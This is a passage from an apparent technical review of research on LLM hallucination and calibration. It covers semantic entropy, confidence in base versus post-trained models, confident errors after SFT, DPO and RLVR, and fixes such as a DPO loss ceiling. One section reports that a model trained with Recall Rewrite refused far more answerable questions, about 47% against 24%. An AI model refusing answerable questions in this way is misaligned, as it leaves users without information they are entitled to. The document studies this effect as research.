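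The researchers tested each fine-tuned model on 500 varied subjects (WildHalu) and on biographies of 500 people. They checked the models' claims against Google results or Wikipedia.

| Training answers | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Base model's own (*FLAME*) | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
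| UNIT | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Using the base model's own answers didn't help, presumably because they contain its errors. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but it also lost the most information. Judging from the figures, it cut unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000 but also cut supported claims by half. UNIT cut unsupported claims by about a third and lost almost no supported ones, so it may be the better choice for someone who wants full answers. The study's main measure doesn't show this trade-off because it counts a refusal as fully supported. Recall Rewrite raised the biography score on that measure from 34.1 to 76.4.

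In a further experiment, the researchers trained three models on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which factual claims stayed in the answers. The fine-tuned model declined 214 of the 500 biographies when the base model knew all the claims, 13 when it knew half of them, and 4 when it knew none. The training data had the same number of refusals each time, so that number alone can't explain the change. The change can be explained by Kang's account, in which a refusal becomes the default only if the unfamiliar examples don't also come with confident answers. The comparison isn't perfect, since the answers with only known claims were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 12.6 for those with only unknown ones.

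Recall Rewrite also increased unnecessary refusals. On a question set where half the questions contained made-up things, the model trained with Recall Rewrite declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% with ordinary SFT. Its precision implies that it also declined about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%.

Some of the lost information was true and easy to check. One Open Assistant answer said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all matter and energy, so the rewriting removed the correct figure. Another answer identified a lyric as the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed it to U2, so the rewriting replaced the training answer with a refusal.

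The recall test is also sometimes wrong. It removed the statement that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 because three of the base model's answers named the wrong city, even though nine of ten gave the right year. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answer.

Stricter filtering won't necessarily fix this, because a model also needs training on facts it recalls unreliably. Gekhman's models were more accurate overall after training on "maybe known" facts than on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5% with early stopping), mainly because they recalled more of the other "maybe known" facts. In Kaplan's experiments, training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to under 5%.

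## Confidence measured by repeated sampling before and after post-training

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. A detector can check for guessing on other questions by sampling many answers to each and measuring how much they vary. This works only if the variation reflects what the model knows, and post-training can change whether it does.

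### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model says ten times where the invented botanist Ilse Varnholt was born, in ten differently worded sentences. Five name Lübeck, three name Hamburg and two name Kiel. The semantic confidence is the share of answers with the most common meaning, which is 0.5 here. Semantic entropy takes the whole spread into account:

SE = −Σ p(C) · log₂ p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers with meaning C. The three towns contribute 0.50, 0.52 and 0.46, so the entropy is about 1.49 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers named Lübeck, and 3.32 if they named ten different towns.

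Entropy can change while confidence stays the same. If five answers named Lübeck and five named Hamburg, the confidence would still be 0.5, but the entropy would drop to 1 bit. Confidence is a probability, so researchers can test its calibration by comparing it directly with accuracy. They mostly use entropy to flag possible hallucinations and evaluate it by AUROC.

Both measures depend on grouping the answers by meaning, since a program that compared only the wording would count ten differently worded sentences as ten different answers even if they all named Lübeck. A common method uses a second model to check whether a new answer and one from an existing group imply each other. If they do, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.

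Grouping can go wrong when a question has several good answers. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) asked a chat model where hydrogen peroxide comes from in the body. Its main answer, the body's cells, was correct, but the repeated answers included neutrophils, phagocytes and "certain cells", so the entropy was high and the correct answer looked suspect.

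### The errors that semantic entropy targets

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the measure to detect "confabulations", their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The method doesn't need correct answers for comparison, so it also works on new questions that people may not be able to answer.

Confabulations are only some of the errors that people call hallucinations. In a post, OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind the method, objected that the word now covers almost every way of being wrong. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every sample, so the entropy will be close to zero. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

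How well repeated sampling works varies a lot between question sets. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it on the chat model GPT-3.5 with twelve answers per question. The AUROC was 0.80 on TriviaQA but only 0.61 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

### Earlier evidence from multiple-choice tests

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the probability the model gives that letter measures its confidence without repeated sampling. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used such questions and found that base models could be well calibrated, that calibration tended to improve with size, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often made it worse.

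OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report plots the model's accuracy against its confidence before and after post-training. The pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning its confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the two matched less closely after post-training. These two plots alone can't show which stage of post-training caused the change.

Developers seem to have stopped publishing this comparison. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

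The multiple-choice results also don't necessarily apply to open questions. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens, so the probability of the first token is a poor measure of confidence in the answer. A model could have accurate probabilities for individual tokens and still be miscalibrated about answers such as towns or dates.

### Why pretraining should calibrate the spread of answers

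*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining could lead to calibrated answers even though no one trains for calibration. The explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling some of its probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues' version covers every level of confidence instead of a single threshold, and it groups texts by meaning.

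Take all the questions on which a model gives 70% of its probability to one answer, and suppose that this answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this split is

−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering the confidence to 60% on all these questions reduces the loss to about 0.673, without the model having to learn any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

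The next step is to assume that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, so a well-trained base model shouldn't have miscalibration that is easy to correct. Researchers have proved similar but weaker statements, but not this one.

The remaining question is when the adjustment is easy. A model can only change the probabilities of tokens, so lowering its confidence in Lübeck from 70% to 60% means changing each next token's probability to

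p(token) · (1 − g + r · g)

and rescaling so that the total is 1. Here g is the chance that an answer continuing with this token will end up naming Lübeck. The factor r is 0.643, which turns odds of 7 to 3 into odds of 6 to 4.

Suppose an answer can start with "Lübeck" (g = 1), "Hamburg" (g = 0) or "She", as in "She was born in" (g = 0.7). After rescaling, the probability of "Lübeck" falls by a seventh and the probability of "Hamburg" rises by a third. "She" keeps its probability because it doesn't yet name a town. If the model begins with "She was born in", it makes the same adjustment when it names the town.

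To do this, the model needs an estimate of g at every token, including before the first one. This means it must predict the spread of its own answers, although it doesn't need to identify the correct one. That seems feasible for a birthplace but is much harder for a long calculation, where the result depends on steps the model hasn't generated yet.

The explanation also depends on the loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often answers are right. SFT uses the same kind of loss, but reinforcement learning doesn't. Suppose the likelier of two towns is the right answer to 60% of a group of questions, and the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions. A 60/40 split gives the lowest log loss. If training instead gives one point for a right answer, naming the likelier town scores 0.6 points on average and naming the other scores 0.4, so the model gets the highest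 reward by always naming the likelier one.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in Tülu 3's last stage, limits this effect but doesn't prevent it. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the best split in this invented case is about 92/8. The most common answer is still right 60% of the time, but a detector that samples repeatedly now measures a confidence of 92%.

### Over 650 tests of base and chat models

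To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, most with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual question datasets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA).

The prompt for each question contained five worked examples in one of three styles. The model had to answer in a word or short phrase, answer in a full sentence, or reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought). The team used chain-of-thought only for mathematics. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and grouped them by meaning. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and its answer counted as right if that group matched the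 reference. They then computed a smoothed version of the ECE.

Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the tests where they answered directly. It made little difference whether they answered with a word or a sentence, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The result also held for mathematics, as long as the model had to answer immediately.

Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The abstract's claim that reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration is stronger than the detailed results, in which miscalibration was common but not universal. The theory allows for exceptions because it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning but doesn't rule it out. Some of the results for short answers to mathematics problems need caution, because several models, especially Qwen models,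 reasoned at length despite the instruction to give only the answer, and the team excluded responses that were too long.

Base models were well calibrated on mathematics without chain-of-thought, but became underconfident with it. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right result, and the other 20 contain various slips that lead to different results. The semantic confidence is only 0.6, but accuracy is close to 100% if the most common result is right on nearly every problem like this one. Chat models that used chain-of-thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems. The factual questions had no chain-of-thought version, so these tests don't show how reasoning affects confidence about a missing birthplace.

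To test the proposed condition itself, the team took five Qwen2.5 base models and trained a small LoRA adapter for each model and answer style. Each adapter had to predict the spread of the model's final answers on GSM8K from the question alone. Where the adapter predicted the spread well, the original model was also well calibrated. The adapters did worst for chain-of-thought and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences, and calibration was also poor in these cases. These results fit the explanation, but they are a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style on a single dataset.

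### Calibration and accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. A weak model can be calibrated if its sampled answers vary a lot on the many questions it gets wrong. The earlier finding that larger base models were better calibrated came from multiple-choice tests, so it may reflect small models' difficulty with that format.

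For overconfident chat models, accuracy limits how large the calibration error can be. A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question has a confidence of 1, so its error is 1 minus its accuracy. The error is 0.6 if the model is right 40% of the time and 0.1 if it is right 90% of the time. A newer chat model can therefore appear better calibrated just because it knows more, even if its repeated answers are no better at showing when it is wrong. Apart from this limit, there was little link between accuracy and calibration in these models either.

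### From Mistral 7B through SFT to DPO

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and the two Zephyr checkpoints made from it, one from after SFT and one from after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were both better calibrated.

The theory predicts this order, because the first two stages use log loss and DPO doesn't. The evidence comes from a single chain based on a 2023 model, and both the data and the objective changed at the DPO stage. Still, this evidence counts against the idea that any training on questions and answers ruins calibration.

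SFT with log loss doesn't guarantee calibration, though. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that language model developers usually stop training before the loss on new data starts to rise, whereas image classifier developers often continue, and some of those classifiers are severely overconfident. By the same reasoning, SFT that continues until the model has memorised its training answers, as in the 50-pass runs by Gekhman and colleagues, could make the model overconfident even without preference tuning.

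### A calibrated model can still sound certain

A well-calibrated base model may still not tell the user when it is unsure. Suppose the model has a semantic confidence of 0.3 on each of 1,000 questions. Its most common answer will be right on about 300 of them. But someone who asks each question once will get 1,000 plainly stated answers, most of them false, with nothing to show which are correct.

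A user sees the uncertainty only by asking the same question again, and measuring it takes many samples. If a model gives an answer half the time, an estimate of that share from ten samples is typically off by about 0.16, and an estimate from 50 by about 0.07. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for repeated sampling limits the practical use of their measure.

Calibration is measured over groups of questions, so a calibrated model's confidence may not help detect individual errors. A model with the same confidence on every question is calibrated if that confidence matches its overall accuracy, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.5. For resampling to catch a base model's errors, the model's confidence must vary between questions as well as be calibrated.

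The theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the pretraining text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. If most web pages repeat a popular error, a model trained on them will probably repeat it too, and resampling won't reveal the error.

### Llama 2 before and after post-training

Cox and colleagues measured how well confidence estimated from repeated sampling ranks right answers above wrong ones in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They call this calibration, but the figures are AUROC. They used 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and sampled twelve answers per question.

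They also divided the twelve answers among different wordings of the question. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" became "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They represented each answer as a list of numbers and measured how widely the lists were scattered, rather than sorting the answers into groups, so that similar answers counted as partly alike.

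| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

When every sample used the same wording of the question, the chat model's AUROC was 0.08 to 0.10 lower than the base model's. Post-training therefore also made confidence scores worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, which wouldn't have happened if it had simply raised every score equally. Rewording the question between samples closed about half of the gap without requiring more answers, and hardly changed the base model's results. The chat model evidently retained some uncertainty that repeating the same wording didn't reveal.

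Using several wordings of each question also helped GPT-3.5, which had no base version available for comparison. With six answers per question, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.76 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.60 to 0.62 on Natural Questions.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the Llama 2 base model generalises well from wording to meaning and that post-training makes a model more sensitive to wording. The second conclusion has better support than the first. With two wordings, the difference between wordings accounted for 38% of the variation in the chat model's TriviaQA answers and 34% in the base model's. For a model that ignored the wording, the figure would be about 17% from random sampling alone. Both models were well above that level, and the gap between them was small.

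These results also aren't directly comparable with Nakkiran's, because Cox and colleagues sampled the Llama models at temperature 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a model gives three towns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each name is a single token, this temperature changes them to about 61%, 26% and 13%, so the sampled answers agree more often than they would at the original probabilities.

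### Ten identical wrong answers

Rewording and resampling both fail to detect a hallucination if the model always gives the same wrong answer. Li, Dai and Li found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, whose questions are based on Wikipedia passages. The semantic entropy in these cases is zero, the same as when the model gives ten identical correct answers.

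One question was what colour the Denver Broncos, an American football team, wore in Super Bowl 50. They wore white, but all nine listed samples gave "Orange", the team's usual colour. Like the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, this error seems to come from a real association rather than a random guess.

A model can give ten identical answers without being almost certain. If an answer has a probability of 0.8, ten samples will all agree on it about 11% of the time, but 50 samples almost never will. Some of the 12% might therefore vary with more sampling. But a detector can also miss hallucinations whose samples do vary. On SQuAD, a threshold that let through 80% of the correct answers also let through 30.3% of the hallucinations.

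To make such errors easier to detect, the researchers fine-tuned models to vary their answers. In the SFT version, each question had several correct answers that differed only in wording. In the DPO version, the preferred response was a list of varied wordings, and the rejected one was a list of near-copies. They hoped that a model would vary only the wording when it had learned the answer, but would also vary the meaning when it hadn't.

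The results for the chat version of Llama 3 8B are below. The first three columns give the AUROC of semantic entropy.

| Fine-tuning | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 0.705 | 0.676 | 69.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.775 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 55.5% |
| SFT on varied answers | 0.807 | 0.749 | 0.711 | 60.8% |
| DPO for varied answers | 0.816 | 0.759 | 0.746 | 69.5% |

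DPO gave the best detection here without lowering accuracy, so preference tuning doesn't have to make answers less varied. The preferences in this experiment explicitly rewarded variety, unlike ordinary preference data. The SFT version improved detection but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by more than eight percentage points. DPO's advantage was less consistent in other models. For the chat version of Mistral 7B on SQuAD, DPO lowered the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.698, while ordinary SFT raised it to 0.749.

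Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 and drawing twelve answers instead of nine did little to improve hallucination detection, leaving the untuned Llama model's AUROC on SQuAD almost unchanged at 0.714. A higher temperature has little effect when a model strongly favours one answer. For example, if "Orange" has a probability of 0.99 and one other colour has the rest, a temperature of 1.2 lowers the probability of "Orange" only to about 0.98.

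After fine-tuning, the model's main answer to the Broncos question changed from orange to crimson, which is also wrong. Its other answers included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and gold. A detector could now flag the question because a range of less plausible mistakes had replaced a plausible one.

The fine-tuned model might serve as a detector for the original one, which would leave the original answers untouched. Li, Dai and Li report that the signal transfers effectively, but in their results it beat the original model's own semantic entropy in only four of nine comparisons, three of them with Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama 3 8B, it was worse on all three datasets.

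All three models in the experiment were chat models, so the 12% figure can't show how much of the repetition came from post-training. The base version of Llama 3 might also answer "Orange" every time, since its pretraining text presumably often associates the Broncos with their usual colour.

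## Confident wrong answers after each post-training stage

Huang and colleagues found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors in chat models as in the matching base models. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.95.

### Five base models and their chat versions

Five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and their chat versions answered 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA, once each, using greedy decoding. A program marked an answer right if it contained one of the listed names for the correct answer. The model's confidence was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The "wrong share" columns below, calculated from the paper's counts, give the percentage of confident answers that were wrong.

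| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Wrong share, base | Wrong share, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

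Chat models give more confident answers than base models, both right and wrong, and this alone raises the number of confident errors. Llama 3.1 8B gave 1,444 confident answers as a base model and 5,592 as a chat model. At the base model's error rate, about 147 of the chat model's confident answers would have been wrong, but 596 were.

The threshold is also less strict than it looks. A three-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, so a perfectly calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of the three-token answers that meet the threshold. The Llama and Nemo chat models are wrong on less than 14% of their confident answers. The Mistral and Qwen chat models are wrong on well over 14%, which would be consistent with good calibration only if their answers were much longer.

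Two people checked 500 of the chat models' confident errors and confirmed 493. Most of the other seven were unclear cases, such as "Woodstock" for Winston Churchill's birthplace, where the listed answer was Blenheim Palace. The real errors included Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, with a confidence of 0.992, and Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, with 0.987. (The capital is Regina, but Saskatoon is the larger city.)

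Huang and colleagues classified only 9.4% of the confident errors as plausible numbers or similar-sounding names that a model produces when it has no relevant knowledge. Most of the others involved a related person, a better-known example or someone from the same period. These resemble the errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect, which are based on real associations.

### Different counts for the same models

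The paper also breaks the results down by dataset. For each model, the PopQA and TriviaQA counts should add up to the total in the main comparison, but they don't.

| Model | Main comparison, base to chat | Sum of the two datasets, base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 to 1,366 (14 times) | 63 to 1,630 (26 times) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 to 1,768 (35 times) | 92 to 924 (10 times) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 to 596 (16 times) | 23 to 672 (29 times) |
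| Qwen3-14B | 104 to 2,061 (20 times) | 113 to 1,130 (10 times) |

Both versions show at least a tenfold rise for all four models, so the increase is much more certain than its size. The effect on accuracy is less clear. In the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy falls from 55.3% to 45.6% after post-training. In the breakdown, it rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. These results can't come from the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

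The main scoring also has no category for abstentions. "I don't know" contains none of the listed names, so it would count as wrong, and as a confident error if its probability was high enough. This probably had little effect on the number of confident errors, because the prompt asked for only a name and none of the 500 checked errors was an abstention. In a later test on questions that four chat models had answered confidently, at most 0.8% of their ordinary replies were abstentions or hedges. The effect on the chat models' overall accuracy could have been larger, because less confident abstentions would also count as wrong.

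### From the base model to RLVR

Huang and colleagues also used the same questions to test the base Llama 3.1 8B model and the three Tülu 3 checkpoints trained from it. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Wrong share of confident answers | First-token entropy |
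|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13% | 1.94 |

SFT increased the number of confident errors about fourfold, while DPO added the largest number. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length can't explain the trend. Confident right answers also became much more common, but the share of confident answers that were wrong tripled, so training also made the model more confident in wrong answers.

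The increase at the last stage is surprising because that stage didn't train on factual questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong reward discourages the model from trying alternatives. This explanation fits the earlier calculation for such a reward, but it depends on a habit learned in mathematics carrying over to factual questions. The training data also changed at each stage, which may have contributed.

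The increase after SFT may be consistent with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found good calibration in another model after SFT. A calibrated model can still have a wrong share of 8% when its answers are three tokens long. Their theory also doesn't guarantee calibration on questions that differ from the SFT data.

The Zephyr models are harder to compare because the SFT model answered in sentences of about 10 to 12 tokens. Everyday words often have several likely alternatives, which lowers the average probability. At a threshold of 0.95, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model, Mistral 7B, to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. At 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

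To avoid the problem of length, Huang and colleagues point to the entropy of the first token, which fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. But the DPO model's answers averaged 29 tokens when right and 41 when wrong, and the first token of an answer that long often just begins a sentence. Low entropy there may not mean the model is certain of the fact, so the Tülu sequence is better evidence.

### How much the chat format contributes

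Part of the increase comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues found this by giving three chat models a plain prompt that contained only a question followed by "A:".

| Model | Base | Chat model, chat format | Chat model, plain prompt | Share of the increase that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

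They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the rise in confident errors. The last column, calculated from their counts, supports this only for Mistral, and barely. For the other two models, most of the increase disappeared without the chat format. The changed weights still matter, since every chat model made at least four times as many confident errors as its base model even with the plain prompt.

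The prompts also differed slightly, although the paper describes them as identical. The base models received two worked examples, about the author of *1984* and the capital of France, and an instruction to give only a name. The plain prompt for the chat models had neither. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same instruction and examples.

### Resampling and other fixes without retraining

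A confident error is hard to catch by asking again. Huang and colleagues resampled 1,000 such errors from the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B, drawing ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7. The wrong answer persisted in 68% of cases for Mistral and 72% for Qwen, and the right answer appeared in 7% and 6%. At temperature 1, the wrong answer persisted less often, in 44% and 50% of cases.

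The paper also reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in chat models, which is almost no better than guessing, but it doesn't state which questions these figures cover. In a separate test on equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers, agreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. The 0.51 probably also comes from confident answers only. If so, a low figure is unsurprising, because a model that gives an answer a probability near 1 rarely gives a different one.

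Cox and colleagues didn't limit their test to confident answers and found a much smaller drop for Llama 2 7B. The 0.51 figure therefore doesn't represent the general effect of post-training on resampling.

Small differences in probability still gave some indication of which confident answers were right. The entropy of the final prediction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. Discarding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral, and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

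The team also tried other fixes that need no retraining, such as asking the model to review its answer. No method removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the confident right answers. Even that figure overstates the gain, because running Mistral again with no fix removed 3.7%.

An instruction to reply "I do not know" when unsure removed 75% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors, but also 35% of its confident right answers. The same instruction removed only 8% of Mistral's confident errors and 3% of its right answers. At least for Qwen, then, a high token probability doesn't prevent the model from declining to answer when the prompt changes.

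### Limiting how far preference tuning goes

Huang and colleagues blame DPO's loss for part of the increase in confident errors. For each pair of answers, DPO measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer y_w and away from the rejected answer y_l since the start of this stage:

Δ = ln[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

where π is the current model's probability and π_ref is the starting model's. The loss is −ln σ(βΔ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its slope with respect to Δ is

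−β · σ(−βΔ)

The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is always negative, so increasing Δ always lowers the loss. The slope's magnitude is 0.5β when βΔ is 0 and 0.018β when βΔ is 4, and it never reaches zero. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model favor the preferred answer more strongly, even if the model hasn't learned which answer is true.

The proof shows only that the push never stops on the training pairs. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting confidence spreads to wrong answers on other questions.

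Their remedy replaces βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling:

M = M₀ · exp(−γH / ln |V|)

Here H is the entropy of the starting model's first-token prediction and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. With M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 if the starting model puts all its probability on one token and 1.4 if it gives every token equal probability. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it no longer changes the model, so training stops sooner on pairs where the starting model's prediction had high entropy.

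The team tested this on the chat version of Mistral 7B with 3,000 preference pairs. Before the extra training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes over the data | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
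| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The headline reduction of 35.3% compares the two methods after eight passes. After one pass, the reduction is 2.4%. The model made 1,615 confident errors before the extra training, and only 56 fewer after eight passes with the ceiling. The ceiling mainly prevents the harm from training too long, and does little to reduce the confident errors the chat model already makes.

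One pass of ordinary DPO added only 15 confident errors. That run was tiny compared with Tülu 3's preference tuning, so both results can be right, but DPO's effect evidently depends on the amount of training and on the model. In Qwen3-8B, DPO didn't produce the same runaway growth in certainty, and the ceiling made almost no difference.

### Wrong answers when the right one was likely

A model can give a wrong answer even when it assigns a substantial probability to the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 18 Qwen and Llama models, half base and half chat, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

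The right answer can begin with several different tokens. The researchers took the 5 to 20 accepted names for each answer, varied the capital letters and spacing, and collected the first token of each version. They then added up the probabilities of all these tokens:

P_mass = Σ P(v), summed over every accepted first token v

The correct answer to one question was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the accepted opening tokens a total probability of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". But the most likely token was "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", at 0.312. Greedy decoding therefore began a wrong answer, even though the accepted openings had a higher total probability. Random sampling would have started with an accepted opening about half the time.

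Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the accepted openings had a total probability of at least 0.2. In Qwen's chat models, commitment failures rose from 16% of errors at 0.8 billion parameters to 41% at 72 billion. In Llama's, they rose from 16% at 1 billion to 47% at 70 billion. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often get answers wrong despite knowing them. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that strong models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

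However, most of these cases are weaker evidence of knowledge than the Saint Basil's Cathedral example. The model chose a wrong first token despite a P_mass of at least 0.2 in only 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors. In the other commitment failures, the first token was acceptable but the answer then went wrong, for example by naming Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model gave a high probability to "Adam Smith", and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the two.

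Some of these errors may be grading mistakes. In the largest Llama chat model, 83% of the answers that started acceptably but were marked wrong still matched an accepted name at the second token. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver" when the correct answer is George Washington. But the grading program searched the response for an accepted name, so it should have marked this example right. The actual cases may include shortened names or correct variants missing from the answer key.

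### Larger models and more certain mistakes

The increase with size doesn't depend on post-training. At 70 billion parameters and above, 40% of the Llama base model's errors and 42% of the Qwen base model's met the 0.2 threshold, close to the chat models' 47% and 41%. When the right answer needed a probability of at least 0.4, the chat models had clearly higher shares than the base models, at 37% versus 20% for Llama and 36% versus 27% for Qwen. Post-training seems to concentrate probability on fewer answers, including right ones that the model then fails to give.

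Post-training also raises the probability that models assign to wrong first tokens. Among errors where the model chose a wrong first token despite a P_mass of at least 0.2, that token's average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen's chat models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama's. In base models it stayed around 0.3 at every size, so size alone doesn't explain the increase.

Cases like Saint Basil's Cathedral, where the model chooses a wrong answer because the right answer's probability is split between several openings, become rare in large chat models. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the most likely accepted opening typically held 99% of the right answer's total probability, but a wrong opening had a higher probability. Grouping the 50 most likely tokens by answer before choosing therefore corrected only 2.4% of these first-token errors in that model, compared with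 5.7% in its base version.

Yeom and colleagues report that in Qwen3.5 9B's chat version, the right answer's total probability averaged about 0.26 in these failures and 0.79 in the correct answers used for comparison. Much of the difference between the two groups is therefore in the total, which seems to contradict their argument that the groups differ in how this probability is distributed, not in how much there is.

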